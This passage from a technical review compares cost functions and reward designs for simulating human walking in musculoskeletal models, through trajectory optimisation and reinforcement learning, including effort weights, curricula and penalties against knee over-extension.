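No single criterion, including cost of transport, produced a good match to the human data. Optimising solely to copy that data gave a result only slightly better than the combination of criteria did. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the body model or the controller, and a better cost function could do little to reduce it.

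Veerkamp and colleagues chose the weights by how well the walk matched the same human data, so 0.72 measures how well the cost can fit a normal walk, not how well it would predict a different gait.

### Walking outside the tuned condition

Afschrift and colleagues tested that kind of prediction. They used a successor to Falisse's body model, with toes, 31 degrees of freedom and 92 muscles. They kept the same form of cost function and tuned its weights by hand for walking at 1.3 metres per second. Without changing the weights, they simulated walking at other speeds, on slopes, in a crouch and with extra mass on different body parts, and compared the results with nine experimental studies.

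The simulations followed changes in joint movement reasonably well at speeds between 0.7 and 1.6 metres per second and on slopes. At 1.8 metres per second and above, the model switched to running, while the human participants were told to keep walking at speeds up to 2 metres per second. The table shows how far the simulated changes from a reference walk differed from the measured ones.

| What varied | Change in stride frequency | Change in metabolic power |
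|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10% too large | 10% too small |
| Added mass | 30% too small | 21% too small |
| Slope | 90% too small | 27% too small |

The predicted energy changes were usually in the right direction, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 over all conditions. Their size was least accurate on slopes, where the muscles have to lift the body. Afschrift and colleagues traced this to the metabolic model, in which the average muscle at its most efficient turned 58% of the energy it used into work, compared with 20 to 30% in laboratory experiments. A cost function with this model therefore underestimates the energy muscles need to do work.

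They then recalculated the energy with a simpler rule from Margaria, which assumes an efficiency of 25% when muscles shorten and 120% when they lengthen and absorb energy. At 1.3 metres per second the fibres did 101 joules of positive work and absorbed 56 joules in each stride. The rule gives

$$\frac{101}{0.25}+\frac{56}{1.2}\approx 451\ \text{joules per stride},$$

or 5.02 joules per kilogram per metre, although people use 3.0 to 3.5. Margaria's rule charges nothing for holding a force without movement, so it should have given too low a figure. The simulated muscles must therefore have been doing too much work. One likely reason is that the model lost 30 joules per stride in the contact between foot and ground, compared with an experimental estimate of 7.6, and the muscles had to replace this energy.

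On level ground, the muscles do too much work and the metabolic model underestimates the energy that work requires, so the two errors roughly cancel. The realistic total is therefore weak evidence that either the muscle work or the metabolic model is right. The same caution applies to Falisse and colleagues' value of 3.55.

When Afschrift and colleagues put Margaria's rule for the metabolic cost of work into the cost function and reran the optimisation, the simulation accurately predicted how metabolic power changes with speed, but its stride frequency and joint moments no longer matched human walking. The original cost function may have produced a realistic gait partly because it compensated for errors in the model of the body.

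### Weights tuned at one speed

Afschrift and colleagues warn that cost function weights found by trial and error at 1.3 metres per second carry a considerable risk of overfitting. Data from a single walking condition are unlikely to be enough to identify the cost function, because different combinations of terms can produce the same movement in one condition but different movements in another.

The two-muscle example has the same problem. Activations of 0.5 and 0.5 fit both an unweighted cost with a very large exponent and a volume-weighted squared cost. Changing the load would not distinguish them, because both predict equal activations at every load. But if the strong muscle had fibres twice as long, and so twice the volume, the weighted cost would give 0.75 for the weak muscle and 0.375 for the strong one, while the unweighted cost would still give 0.5 for each. A researcher therefore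 has to choose conditions in which the candidate costs predict different activations.

Candidate cost functions are harder to tell apart in walking because activation, energy and joint acceleration tend to rise together. Their weights may also compensate for errors in the body model. Afschrift and colleagues point out that no experimental evidence supports squaring metabolic power or penalizing joint acceleration, and that a better model might need neither.

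*Muscle weakness but also contractures contribute to the progressive gait pathology in children* (2025) uses a cost function with the same four main terms for children with a muscle-wasting disease, and rescales two of the weights to body size. If the weights partly compensate for errors in a model of a healthy adult, they may not suit a weaker and smaller body.

Some results suggest that the weights work beyond the walk they were tuned on. Falisse and colleagues tuned their cost at 1.33 metres per second, and their model switched from walking to running at 2.23 metres per second, slightly above the reported human range of 1.89 to 2.16. When they weakened its hip or calf muscles, it adopted gaits that clinicians see in patients with similar weakness. In *Predicting gait adaptations due to ankle plantarflexor muscle weakness and contracture* (2019), Ong, Geijtenbeek and colleagues also set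 their weights by hand, and a single set reproduced the main human trends in movement, joint moments and energy from 0.5 to 2 metres per second.

These successes may be due as much to the body as to the cost function. Falisse and colleagues got human-like walks from several cost functions, and suggest that skeletal and muscle mechanics partly determine the gait. If so, a cost function with the wrong weights can still predict gaits in new conditions fairly well, as long as the body allows few alternatives.

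One remedy is inverse optimal control. Denayer and colleagues describe studies in which an inner optimisation predicts a walk and an outer one adjusts the weights until the walk matches recorded data. This replaces choosing the weights by trial and error, but it would overfit in the same way if the recordings covered only one speed. Afschrift and colleagues recommend using data from a broad range of conditions.

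### Whether people minimise energy

The experimental evidence that people choose gaits to save energy rests mainly on features of gait that are easy to vary. Falisse and colleagues cite studies in which people chose step lengths and frequencies close to those that minimise the cost of transport, and others in which people kept adjusting their gait as they walked, moving toward the one that used the least energy. But some people adopted that gait only after researchers told them to explore different ways of walking.

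Simulations give less support to the idea that people minimise only energy. Removing the square from the metabolic term produced a swaying trunk even with the other terms in place, and Veerkamp and colleagues found a poor match when they minimised cost of transport alone. Neither result rules out energy as the main objective, because both depend on metabolic models whose estimates of the energy muscles use are doubtful. Minimising an inaccurate estimate could produce a strange gait in simulation even if people do minimise the energy they use.

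An experiment on people avoids this difficulty. *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* (McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues, 2022) compared uphill walking with walking in a crouch under a virtual ceiling at 93% of body height. As Afschrift and colleagues describe the results, crouched walking took about as much energy as walking up a 12% slope, but people preferred the crouch only once the slope exceeded 12 to 18%. On some slopes they apparently used extra energy to avoid loading their leg muscles so heavily. Their preference still switched close to the slope at which the two ways of walking took equal energy, so energy could still be a large part of what they minimised.

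Afschrift and colleagues tested whether their cost function predicts the choice people make between crouched and uphill walking. The function penalises both energy use and muscle activation, but it gave crouched walking a lower cost than uphill walking at every slope they tested, starting at 6%. It therefore favours a crouch where a person would walk upright up the hill. The same function produces a normal walk on level ground, but that simulation does not compare the two options.

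Even an accurately modelled metabolic cost may differ only slightly between some gaits. Johnson and colleagues weakened one leg of a planar model with 24 muscles and found that the lowest-effort walk was often lopsided. Adding terms that made the steps more even raised metabolic cost by only about 4%. A difference that small can still affect which gait an optimiser selects at a fixed speed, but if a policy is also rewarded for speed, the reward for walking slightly faster could easily outweigh it.

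## Adding an effort cost to reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning policy can trade effort against speed, so its designer has to decide how much effort a given gain in speed is worth. An effort weight that works for a policy that can already walk can prevent an untrained policy from learning at all.

### Why a fixed weight is hard to set

Suppose a walker receives a reward of at most 1 per time step for its speed, minus $\alpha$ times the sum of its cubed muscle activations. An untrained walker that activates all 90 muscles of H2190 at 0.5 has a sum of 11.25. A trained walker in the same body can walk with a sum of about 1.5, roughly the level that Schumacher and colleagues reached.

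| Weight $\alpha$ | Cost per step, beginner | Cost per step, trained walker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.15 |

At the lower weight, the effort penalty is small enough for the beginner to experiment. But relaxing its muscles can raise the trained walker's reward by at most 0.015 per step, so a wasteful gait is likely to persist. At the higher weight, the trained walker has a substantial incentive to save effort, but the beginner's penalty exceeds any reward it could get for speed. The quickest way for the beginner to increase its reward is to switch its muscles off. It may also gain by falling early, because that ends a run of negative rewards.

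Schumacher and colleagues found that a weight on the effort cost large enough to produce economical walking late in training made performance collapse when they applied it from the start. They conjecture that the policy learns to send commands near zero before it encounters any of the other rewards.

### The walking reward

Their reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{vel}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}}$$

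The speed term depends on the forward speed $v$ in metres per second:

$$r_{\text{vel}} = \begin{cases}\exp\left[-(v-1.2)^2\right] & \text{if } v<1.2\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The target of 1.2 metres per second is close to the speed at which people use the least energy per metre. The reward is 0.24 for standing still and 0.96 for walking at 1.0 metres per second, so speeding up from there to the target adds very little. The reward is flat above the target, so this term doesn't stop the walker from going faster. Schumacher and colleagues observed that the effort cost did, since more speed takes more muscle activity.

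The effort cost adds three charges over the $M$ muscles:

$$c_{\text{effort}} = \alpha(t)\sum_{m} a_m^3 + \frac{w_1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(u_m-u_m^{\text{prev}}\right)^2 + w_2\sum_{m}\left[a_m>0.15\right]$$

The cubed-activation term is the fatigue-like penalty from trajectory optimisation, with a weight $\alpha(t)$ that changes during training. The next term penalises any change in excitation since the previous time step. This penalty is small. With the published weight $w_1=0.097$, it would be only 0.024 per time step for a walker that switched every excitation between 0 and 0.5 at each time step.

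The last penalty counts the muscles whose activation is above 15%. Cubing barely penalises low activity, whereas the count penalises 20% activation as much as 50%. Schumacher and colleagues found that they needed the count, although in theory minimising the other two penalties should already leave most muscles quiet. The count's weight in the settings published with their preprint is 1.579. If the printed formula is taken literally, the penalty for a single active muscle would exceed the most the speed term can contribute, so the software probably scales the terms differently.

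The pain cost is the pair of penalties, on joint limits and foot forces, that the researchers also used for running.

The researchers also capped every excitation at 0.5 to reduce effort. The cap halves the active force available from each muscle, so unlike an effort cost, it prevents the walker from using any gait that needs more force, whatever the reward.

The researchers chose the reward's four fixed weights by comparing the average simulated stride with human strides, so human data shaped the reward even though no policy tracked a recorded motion. They used the same weights for all four models.

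### How the effort weight adapts

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero. After each episode, the algorithm adds up the speed rewards alone and updates a running average, which keeps 80% of its old value and takes 20% from the new episode. It compares this average with a threshold of 1,000. A second running average, between 0 and 1, records how consistently the walker has been above the threshold. The effort weight then changes by a step $\Delta\alpha$, initially 0.0009, according to this rule:

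| Average speed reward | Recent record | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Below 0.5 (newly good) | $\Delta\alpha$ shrinks by 10%; $\alpha$ stays the same |
| Above the threshold | Above 0.5 (good for some time) | $\alpha$ rises by $\Delta\alpha$ |
| Below the threshold | Any | $\alpha$ falls by $\Delta\alpha$ |

The 2025 paper has a plus sign in the last case, but its text describes a decrease and the preprint has a minus sign. The printed rule would also make $\alpha$ negative before the walker first succeeds, which would reward effort, so the software presumably keeps $\alpha$ from falling below zero.

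When a walker first passes the threshold, its record takes four episodes to climb above 0.5. The step shrinks in each of these episodes, reaching about 0.0006 before the weight starts to rise. At that rate, the weight would take about 170 good episodes to reach 0.1. If the higher weight ruins the walking, it falls until the walker recovers, and the step shrinks again before the weight next rises. After ten complete collapses and recoveries, the step would be about 1.5% of its original size. Without this shrinking, the walker could keep collapsing and recovering indefinitely with no lasting drop in effort.

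In small models the effort weight rose quickly, and its rate of increase needed adjusting only once or twice. Training on the complex models collapsed many times before the increase was slow enough, and their weights levelled off at lower values. All four models therefore use the same rule to set the trade-off between speed and effort, but the resulting trade-offs differ.

A changing reward creates a problem for learning algorithms that reuse old experience. Here the algorithm stores up to a million past steps and trains on random samples from them. A step with a cubed sum of 5 has an effort cost of 0.05 when the weight $\alpha$ is 0.01, but 0.5 once $\alpha$ reaches 0.1. If the stored reward included the old effort cost, the policy would learn from outdated rewards. Schumacher and colleagues therefore calculate the effort cost only when they draw a step from storage, using the current weight.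 All the stored steps stay usable because the muscle activity recorded in them doesn't change with $\alpha$.

### The walks of the four models

The researchers trained each model for 100 million steps with each of ten random seeds. For comparison, they optimised five reflex-based controllers on the planar model. The match in the table is the share of the gait cycle during which the simulated curve lies inside the human range.

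| Controller and model | Match with human data | Mean cubed activation | Distance on rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes, H0918 | 0.68 | 0.041 | 2.46 m |
| Learned, H0918 | 0.67 | 0.013 | 10.42 m |
| Learned, H1622 | 0.73 | 0.015 | 5.6 m |
| Learned, H2190 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 10.59 m |
| Learned, MyoLeg | 0.43 | 0.013 | Not tested |

The match is strict in one way, because a natural curve shifted by a few degrees can score badly. Its strictness also depends on the human range, which the 2025 paper defines as one standard deviation in one place and as the minimum to maximum over all participants in another. The second range is easier to stay within.

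The scores are also the best that training produced, because the researchers checked every saved policy from all ten seeds and kept the one that matched people most closely. That policy may not have earned the highest reward, so a score of 0.73 shows that the method can produce such a gait, but not that this gait earns more reward than the others the method found.

The two models with about 20 muscles walked most like people, although their feet didn't roll properly at the ankle. H2190 bent its knee too little. MyoLeg swayed sideways and its ground reaction force lacked the double peak, perhaps because of its simpler muscle and contact models. All four models used little effort, but low effort doesn't guarantee a human gait. MyoLeg had the same mean cubed activation as H0918 but matched human walking much less closely.

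In the planar model the learned and reflex-based walkers matched people equally well, though Schumacher and colleagues judged the reflex-based gait more natural, and its muscle activity was smoother. The learned walker coped better with rough ground. Although it had trained only on flat ground, it typically crossed a whole course of ten one-metre tiles with random slopes of up to 5 degrees, while the reflex-based walkers fell after two or three tiles. This may be partly because the learned walker had practised from varied starting positions, whereas the reflex-based controllers were so sensitive to their starting position that the same variation would have made them fall. This reflex-based controller didn't produce a stable gait in the other three models, so there is no such comparison in 3D.

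### Removing terms and trying other costs

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Schumacher and colleagues trained policies with three reduced versions of it. The first set $\alpha$ to zero, which removed the cubed activations but kept the other effort penalties. The second removed all effort penalties and the cap on excitation. The third rewarded only speed, so it also left out the pain penalties. Averaged over ten seeds, the full reward gave the closest match with human movement and the lowest muscle activity. The version without cubed activations used more effort than the full reward but less than the other two. The speed-only version gave the worst gaits.

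These tests show that the effort costs help, but not whether adapting the weight $\alpha$ helps. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes a cost, but testing the adaptation would require comparing it with a constant positive weight. The tests also don't separate the effect of the effort costs from that of the cap, because the version without effort costs had no cap either.

The researchers did try a constant effort weight, along with several other changes, and describe the results briefly:

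- With a constant weight, a metabolic cost or a cost of transport, muscle activity was sometimes low, but the movement was further from human data.
- Higher exponents on activation, penalties for contact between limbs and penalties based on joint angles gave no improvement.
- Prescribing a stepping rhythm, holding some joints at set angles or limiting trunk rotation made the gait more stable, but it prevented the policy from reducing effort and did not lead to natural movement.

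They conjectured from the results with the metabolic costs that minimising energy is not enough to produce a human-like gait when the learner is as flexible as a reinforcement-learning agent.

### Raising the weight in stages

Weng, Hashemi and Arami (2021) had earlier used a similar idea, with a fixed sequence of training stages, in *Natural Walking With Musculoskeletal Models Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the planar, 18-muscle model from the Learning to Run contest to stand, then to step, then to move forward at 1.2 metres per second, and only then added a penalty for effort.

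*Recovering Optimal Cost Functions for Natural Walking* (Weng, 2022) describes a reward with seven terms, covering forward speed, footsteps, staying upright, muscle activation, overextended joints, instability and jerky movement. After adding the instability penalty, the researchers raised the weight on cubed activation from 5 to 20 in steps of 5, letting training settle each time. They accepted an increase only if the forward reward fell by no more than 5%. At a weight of 5, tensing all 18 muscles to 0.5 reduces the reward by about 1.1, compared with a forward reward of at most 4. At a weight of 20, the reduction is 4.5, which a policy early in training could not have offset. The researchers added the penalty on jerky movement last.

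The hip and knee angles of the finished walker correlated with human data at 0.95 and 0.83, but the ankle only at 0.39. It walked on its toes and didn't straighten its knee enough before the foot landed. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that this schedule would need retuning by hand for each new model, because some of its terms and steps are specific to one body. Their own rule avoids this retuning, but it led to many collapses in the complex models.

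Weng also trained two walkers without the initial lessons, for the same number of training steps. One had the same reward the staged walker had at the end of those lessons. Both of these walkers learned to drag a foot, while the staged walker took fairly even steps.

In *Bioinspired morphology and task curricula for learning locomotion in bipedal muscle-actuated systems*, Badie, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025) have since extended staged training to the body as well as the task.

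### Effort scoring in the Learn to Move contest

The organisers of the Learning to Run contest also added an effort cost. In the 2019 edition, Learn to Move, entrants had to steer a 3D body with 22 muscles toward two targets within 25 seconds. Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*, give the score for the footsteps as

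$$R_{\text{step}} = \sum_{\text{steps}}\left(10\,\Delta t_{\text{step}} - 3\,c_v - c_e\right), \qquad c_e = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{step}}\ \sum_m a_m^2\,\Delta t.$$

A footstep earns 10 points for each second it lasts. It loses 3 points for every metre between where the body ends up and where the target velocity would have taken it. It also loses points equal to the squared muscle activations, summed over all the muscles and the duration of the step. Because points are earned for time, many short steps earn no more than a few long ones. Velocity is averaged over each step, so the body can speed up and slow down within a step, as people do.

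A walker could earn up to 250 points this way, another 250 for not falling, and 500 for reaching each target. An average squared activation of 0.09 over all 22 muscles would subtract about 50 points in a full run. Halving every activation would reduce that penalty by 37 points, or about 2.5% of the maximum score of 1,500. The effort penalty could separate two entries that both reached the targets, but it had little influence on whether they walked forward or shuffled sideways.

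Of 323 teams, only the top three completed the task. The winners, Zhou and colleagues, trained their policy to run fast, then to run more slowly, and then to walk. They added the target velocities and low effort as goals at the end. This gave a more natural walk than training at walking speed from the start. Song and colleagues suggest that few gaits are possible at very high speed and most of them resemble human sprinting, so a sprint is a good starting point for learning to walk. The second and third entries often side-stepped toward the target.

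Even the winning walk was less humanlike than those produced by trajectory optimisation and reflex-based models. Song and colleagues point out that the policy also had to start, stop and turn sharply, which made it harder to perfect any one movement.

### A flexible learner or a stalled search

Trajectory optimisation produces human-like walks from costs that include energy, and the conjecture that energy is too weak an incentive for a flexible learner has to account for this. A trajectory optimiser is almost as flexible, since it can choose the excitation of every muscle at every moment. But researchers restrict its options in other ways. Falisse and colleagues fixed the speed and required a symmetrical stride, which ruled out, whatever the cost function, the limping and lurching that a reinforcement-learning policy can produce.

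Trajectory optimisation doesn't show that energy alone is sufficient either, because Falisse and colleagues' cost function had several other terms. Veerkamp and colleagues optimised a reflex-based controller, which is far less flexible than a neural network, almost entirely for cost of transport, and the resulting gait matched human walking poorly. So the metabolic costs that failed for Schumacher and colleagues might have failed with a less flexible controller too.

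Weng compared the learned gait with a walk computed by trajectory optimisation, which minimised muscle activation on the same planar body at the same average speed. The two gaits correlated at 0.99 for the hip, 0.98 for the knee and 0.93 for the ankle. Correlation ignores constant offsets, and the learned ankle angle was shifted, but the two walks were much closer to each other than to a person's. The learner's flexibility therefore didn't lead it far from the optimiser's solution. The poor match with human ankles probably comes from the body model or from what the two objectives have in common.

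An alternative explanation for the gaits that Schumacher and colleagues obtained with metabolic costs is that the policy got stuck in a local optimum and never found a human-like walk that would have earned more reward. The order of training matters, since Weng's foot-dragging walker and his evenly stepping one trained for the same number of steps and finished under the same reward. In Learn to Move, the most natural of the three leading entries also scored highest, which suggests that the side-steppers had missed a better gait. Song and colleagues also attribute such gaits to policies getting stuck in local optima. Schumacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Systems*, identifies the surplus of muscles as a key problem that worsens exploration, which makes getting stuck more likely.

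One way to separate the explanations would be to continue training a policy that already walks like a person, with a metabolic cost added. If the gait stayed human-like, that would suggest that the search caused the earlier failures. If the gait became odd while the reward rose, the cost itself would be the cause. Schumacher and colleagues don't report such a test.

A more recent experiment favours their conjecture. In *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained H2190 with a penalty on squared activation and rewards for steady speed and a steady head. One policy controlled every muscle separately, while the other could activate the leg muscles only in fixed groups derived from one man's walking. Both learned stably with a constant effort weight, so adapting the weight isn't always necessary.

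The policy with separate control learned faster and earned more reward, but its movement was less human. Its knees moved in ways that people's don't, and its muscle activity fell outside the variation between people for five of the eight muscles compared with EMG. The grouped policy's activity stayed within that variation for all eight. A stalled search can't explain why the less human gait scored higher, because the reward favoured it over the more human one. Another human-like gait might still outscore both, since the fixed groups could have kept the grouped policy from reaching it.

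## Forces and work that the cost function does not charge for

An effort cost penalises only muscle activity. A walker can reduce the penalty by moving efficiently, but also by using support that needs no muscle, such as the end stop of a joint. In that case the effort cost creates the exploit, and a higher effort weight strengthens the incentive to use it. Metabolic costs have a related weakness, because their models may underestimate the energy that some kinds of muscle activity use.

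### Resting on the knee's end stop

Schumacher and colleagues report that minimising muscle activity can lead to massive over-extension of the knee, with the joint limit holding the leg straight. Suppose a 70 kg walker stands on one leg, so that the ground pushes up with about 690 N. If the knee is bent and its axis lies 5 cm in front of the line of this force, the force produces a torque of about 34 N m that tends to bend the knee further. The muscles at the front of the thigh have to resist this torque. An extensor with a maximum torque of 150 N m, like the one in the earlier example, needs an activation of 0.23 to do so.

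If the knee instead bends backward until its axis lies 5 cm behind the line of force, the same 34 N m torque pushes it further into over-extension. The end stop resists this torque, so every muscle at the knee can be off.

A straight knee on the line of force needs no torque either, but the slightest disturbance will bend it. An over-extended knee pressed against its stop is stable, because the body's weight pushes it back after a small knock. Over-extension therefore saves effort and helps the walker stay upright, both of which the reward favours.

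The end stops in Hyfydy and MuJoCo let a joint go slightly past its limit and then push back with a force that represents soft tissue. A person who loaded a knee this way might injure it, but the simulated tissue can't tear. A gait that loads the knee this way is unlike how people walk, but it breaks no law of physics, and a muscle model can't prevent it because the gait needs hardly any muscle.

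### Penalties for pain

Schumacher and colleagues' remedy was to penalise the loads directly. They call this cost pain, by which they mean mechanical loads that could lead to injury:

$$c_{\text{pain}} = w_3\sum_i \tau_i^{\text{lim}} + w_4\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{F_{\text{left}}+F_{\text{right}}}{W}-1.2\right)$$

Here $\tau_i^{\text{lim}}$ is the torque from the end stop of joint $i$, $F_{\text{left}}$ and $F_{\text{right}}$ are the ground forces on the feet, and $W$ is body weight. Schumacher and colleagues' preprint gives weights of 0.131 for joint limits and 0.073 for ground force. If the torque is in newton metres, a torque of 34 N m from the knee's end stop incurs a penalty of about 4.5 per time step, while the speed reward is at most 1. The penalty for a landing at twice body weight is only 0.06. The software may scale these terms differently, but as printed, the joint penalty practically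 rules out the exploit, while the ground-force penalty only discourages hard landings.

A walker can also save effort by landing hard. If it bends its knee after contact, it must use its muscles to absorb the impact, whereas a straight leg passes much of the impact through bone. This may be why the straight-legged gaits in Ackermann and van den Bogert's study had high impact forces.

The joint penalty applies to torque rather than angle. Penalizing the angle brought no improvement, possibly because a stiff stop can carry a large torque when the joint is only slightly past its limit. In MyoLeg, the penalty excludes the kneecap's internal joints because including them gave poor results.

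No reported test removes the pain penalties while keeping the effort cost. The penalties do seem to help, since the gaits were worst under the speed-only reward, which had neither term, and better with the pain penalties alone. But without an effort cost, a walker has no such cost to reduce by resting on its knee, so this comparison can't show how well the penalties prevent that exploit when effort is penalized.

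The researchers also count their penalty on leg collisions in running as pain. The penalty rises with contact force to a maximum of 10 per time step. A runner at 5 metres per second receives a speed reward of 5 per time step, so a penalty at half the maximum cancels that reward.

### The same repair in trajectory optimisation

Falisse and colleagues' cost function contains a similar penalty on passive joint torque. With the weights filled in, the full function is

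$$J=\frac{1}{d}\int_0^{t_f}\left(\frac{500}{M}\langle\dot E^2\rangle+2000\,\langle a^2\rangle+50{,}000\,\langle\ddot q^2\rangle+1000\,\langle T_p^2\rangle+10^6\,\langle e_{\text{arms}}^2\rangle\right)dt+J_p.$$

The angle brackets denote averages, first over 92 muscles in the first two terms, then over 21 joint accelerations in the legs and trunk, 15 passive torques and eight arm-motor commands. $M$ is body mass and $t_f$ is the duration of half a gait cycle. The small term $J_p$, with a weight of 0.001, penalises the other quantities the optimiser controls, so that the problem has a unique solution. The weights don't show which term matters most, because the terms have different units.

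The knee over-extended when Falisse and colleagues removed the passive-torque term, and Veerkamp and colleagues penalised the same exploit in their reflex-based walker. The problem therefore arises with reinforcement learning, trajectory optimisation and tuned reflexes, which suggests that the objective and the body model cause it, rather than the optimiser getting stuck.

Even with the penalty on passive torque, Falisse and colleagues' simulated walker kept its knee too straight in mid-stance. They suggest that the lack of any stability requirement may be the reason. When both muscle use and passive torque are penalized, the cost is lowest with the knee nearly straight and on the line of force, where it needs little of either. A person would have to keep correcting this balance, but the simulation contains no disturbances to correct for.

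The joint-acceleration term is harder to justify as a real load. Falisse and colleagues lowered its weight in their tests but did not remove it. They can't tell whether people try to move smoothly or whether the term makes up for something missing from the model, such as damping in soft tissue.

Van Den Bosch, D’Hondt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the contribution of musculoskeletal impairments to altered gait kinematics*, reused the four main terms for eight people with cerebral palsy. They multiplied the passive-torque weight by

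$$s_4=\left(\frac{M_0L_0}{M L}\right)^2,$$

where $M$ and $L$ are the person's mass and height and $M_0$ and $L_0$ are those of the original model. For a child with half the mass and 80% of the height, the weight rises by a factor of 6.25. In the same posture, the child's joints carry about 40% of the original torque, so the squared penalty stays the same.

Their model had no contact forces between limbs, so one leg could have passed through the other without adding to the cost. They prevented this by requiring a minimum distance between body segments. Unlike a penalty, this constraint holds no matter how much violating it would lower the cost.

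### The cost of lengthening muscles

Muscles often exert force while being stretched, as those at the front of the thigh do when the knee bends after landing. During this eccentric work, the muscle absorbs mechanical energy. *Muscle force, work and cost* (Ortega, Lindstedt and colleagues, 2015) traces the study of its energy cost to Fenn, who observed nearly a century earlier that the energy a contraction uses depends on whether the muscle shortens or lengthens.

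As a muscle lengthens faster, the heat it produces first falls and then rises in proportion to the work done on the muscle, according to Jessup, Kelly and colleagues (2026) in *Dissecting the Metabolic Costs of Uphill and Downhill Walking*. Metabolic models simplify this pattern in different ways, with very different results. Suppose a muscle resists with 1,000 N while it lengthens at 0.1 metres per second, so that it absorbs 100 watts. Suppose also that activating it and maintaining the force would produce 60 watts of heat if its length were constant.

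| Rule for the lengthening muscle | Metabolic power |
|---|---|
| Subtract the absorbed work and add no heat for it | −40 W |
| Treat all the absorbed work as heat | 60 W |
| Do the same, but halve the 60 W | 30 W |
| Use Margaria's efficiency of 120% | 83 W |

The halving is only an illustration, but Konno, Lichtwark and Dick (2025) use a rule of this kind in *Using physiologically based models to predict in vivo skeletal muscle energetics*. They assume that all the absorbed work eventually becomes heat, and they reduce the other heat while the muscle lengthens.

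A cost function that subtracts absorbed work underestimates the energy needed to speed up a limb and then brake it, or to drop the body and catch it. In Afschrift and colleagues' level walk, the subtraction would reduce the counted work from 101 to 45 joules per stride. A bouncing gait that did 151 joules of positive work and absorbed 106 would have the same net work, so only the extra heat from its muscles would raise its calculated energy use.

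Conversely, a model that overestimates the energy muscles use while lengthening penalizes bending the knee after landing too heavily, so a stiff-legged landing scores better than it should.

*The metabolic cost of in vivo constant muscle force production* (2019) gives evidence that absorbing work does not fully offset the metabolic energy used to do positive work. Van der Zee, Lemaire and van Soest had people move the knee at constant torque with zero net mechanical work. Metabolic power was higher when the muscle fibres did substantial positive work, even though the muscles absorbed an equal amount. The heat of shortening could explain part of the difference.

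Falisse and colleagues, who swapped metabolic models, come closest to showing how these rules affect an optimiser. They traced differences in joint angles to lengthening heat, but these differences are a shift in posture and not a demonstrated exploit. The other terms in the cost function stayed in place and may have limited the change. Konno and colleagues note that predictions of the metabolic cost of walking range from 2.45 to 7.15 joules per kilogram per metre depending on the model, compared with a measured 3.35.

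Walking on slopes is a stronger test because muscles absorb more energy downhill. Jessup and colleagues analysed 12 people walking on slopes between −15% and 15%, and split the simulated energy into one part for activating muscle and maintaining force, and another for work and length changes. The force-related part rose with steepness in both directions, while the work-related part rose from downhill to uphill. Summed over the eight muscles they had checked against recordings, the simulated power followed the measured power closely (adjusted $R^2=0.95$) but was too low in absolute terms. This supports the model's account of how energy changes between slopes, but doesn't show that it ranks different gaits correctly on the same slope, which an optimiser relies on.

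### The cost of changing force quickly

Many metabolic models also have no separate term for the energy used to change force quickly. In *The high energetic cost of rapid force development* (2021), van der Zee and Kuo had nine people push against a fixed support with their knees, so that the torque rose and fell smoothly between 0 and 22 N m. When the rhythm increased from 0.5 to 2.5 cycles per second, their metabolic power above rest rose from 10.5 to 46.8 watts, although the average torque stayed at about 11 N m.

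| Part of the cost | Power at 2.5 cycles per second | Growth with frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Average force | 7.8 W | None |
| Work of the fibres in stretching elastic tissue | 20.1 W | Proportional |
| Rate of force change | 18.9 W | With the square |

The fibres did work even though the knee was still, because they shortened as they stretched the tendon. The cost of force rate grows with the square of the frequency because a faster rhythm has more contractions per second and each contraction uses more energy. Van der Zee and Kuo attribute the extra energy to calcium. Force lags behind the calcium in the fibre, so a quick rise in force needs a larger release of calcium, which the fibre then uses energy to pump back. They didn't measure this part separately, but assumed an efficiency for the work and fitted the other two parts to the total.

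A Hill-type muscle model accounts for some of this cost without a separate term. Konno and colleagues simulated the same task and found that at higher frequencies the fibres shortened faster and needed more activation to produce the same force. Activation rose by 85%, close to the measured increase in EMG. Their model predicted a rise of 8.8 watts for one leg, about half the measured 18.2 watts. An earlier model had predicted only about 7% of the rise. Konno and colleagues suggest that other muscles tensing during the task could explain some of the remaining gap, so the size of the missing cost is still uncertain.

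A model that underestimates the energy needed to change force quickly penalizes brief bursts of muscle activity too little. A simulated walker could therefore take short, rapid steps, push off abruptly or tremble without the full energy penalty. Doubling the movement frequency at the same force doubles the energy used for work but quadruples the energy used to change force. The effect could be large in a swinging leg. Van der Zee and Kuo cite an experiment in which a 45% increase in swing frequency raised energy use three- to fourfold.

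Both studies prescribed the force, so they can't show whether an optimiser would use this gap. Rebula and Kuo's work-minimising model produced abrupt ground forces until they penalised force rate. But that model had no muscles, so it had no activation delay or force-velocity curve to make abrupt forces harder.

In full muscle-driven models, other penalties may hide the gap. Schumacher and colleagues penalise changes in excitation, and Falisse and colleagues penalise joint acceleration. The small term $J_p$ also includes the rate of change of tendon force, but only for numerical reasons. A measured cost of force rate might eventually replace such terms. *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements* tests whether this cost can explain why people reach smoothly. The study measured whole-body energy use and estimated force rate from joint torque, with the arms supported against gravity,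 so its cost formula can't be applied directly to walking.

### Whether the added penalties are only corrections

One objection to these penalties is that researchers add them to suppress unnatural movements they have seen, then attribute the natural gait that remains to minimising effort. The objection is stronger because Schumacher and colleagues and Falisse and colleagues both tuned their weights toward human gait.

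Schumacher and colleagues reply that their pain terms represent real loads on tissue and vanish close to normal gait, so they don't bias the solution further. This is a good defence of the joint-limit penalty. If the joints never reach their limits in a normal walk, the penalty can exclude over-extension but can't favour one normal walk over another.

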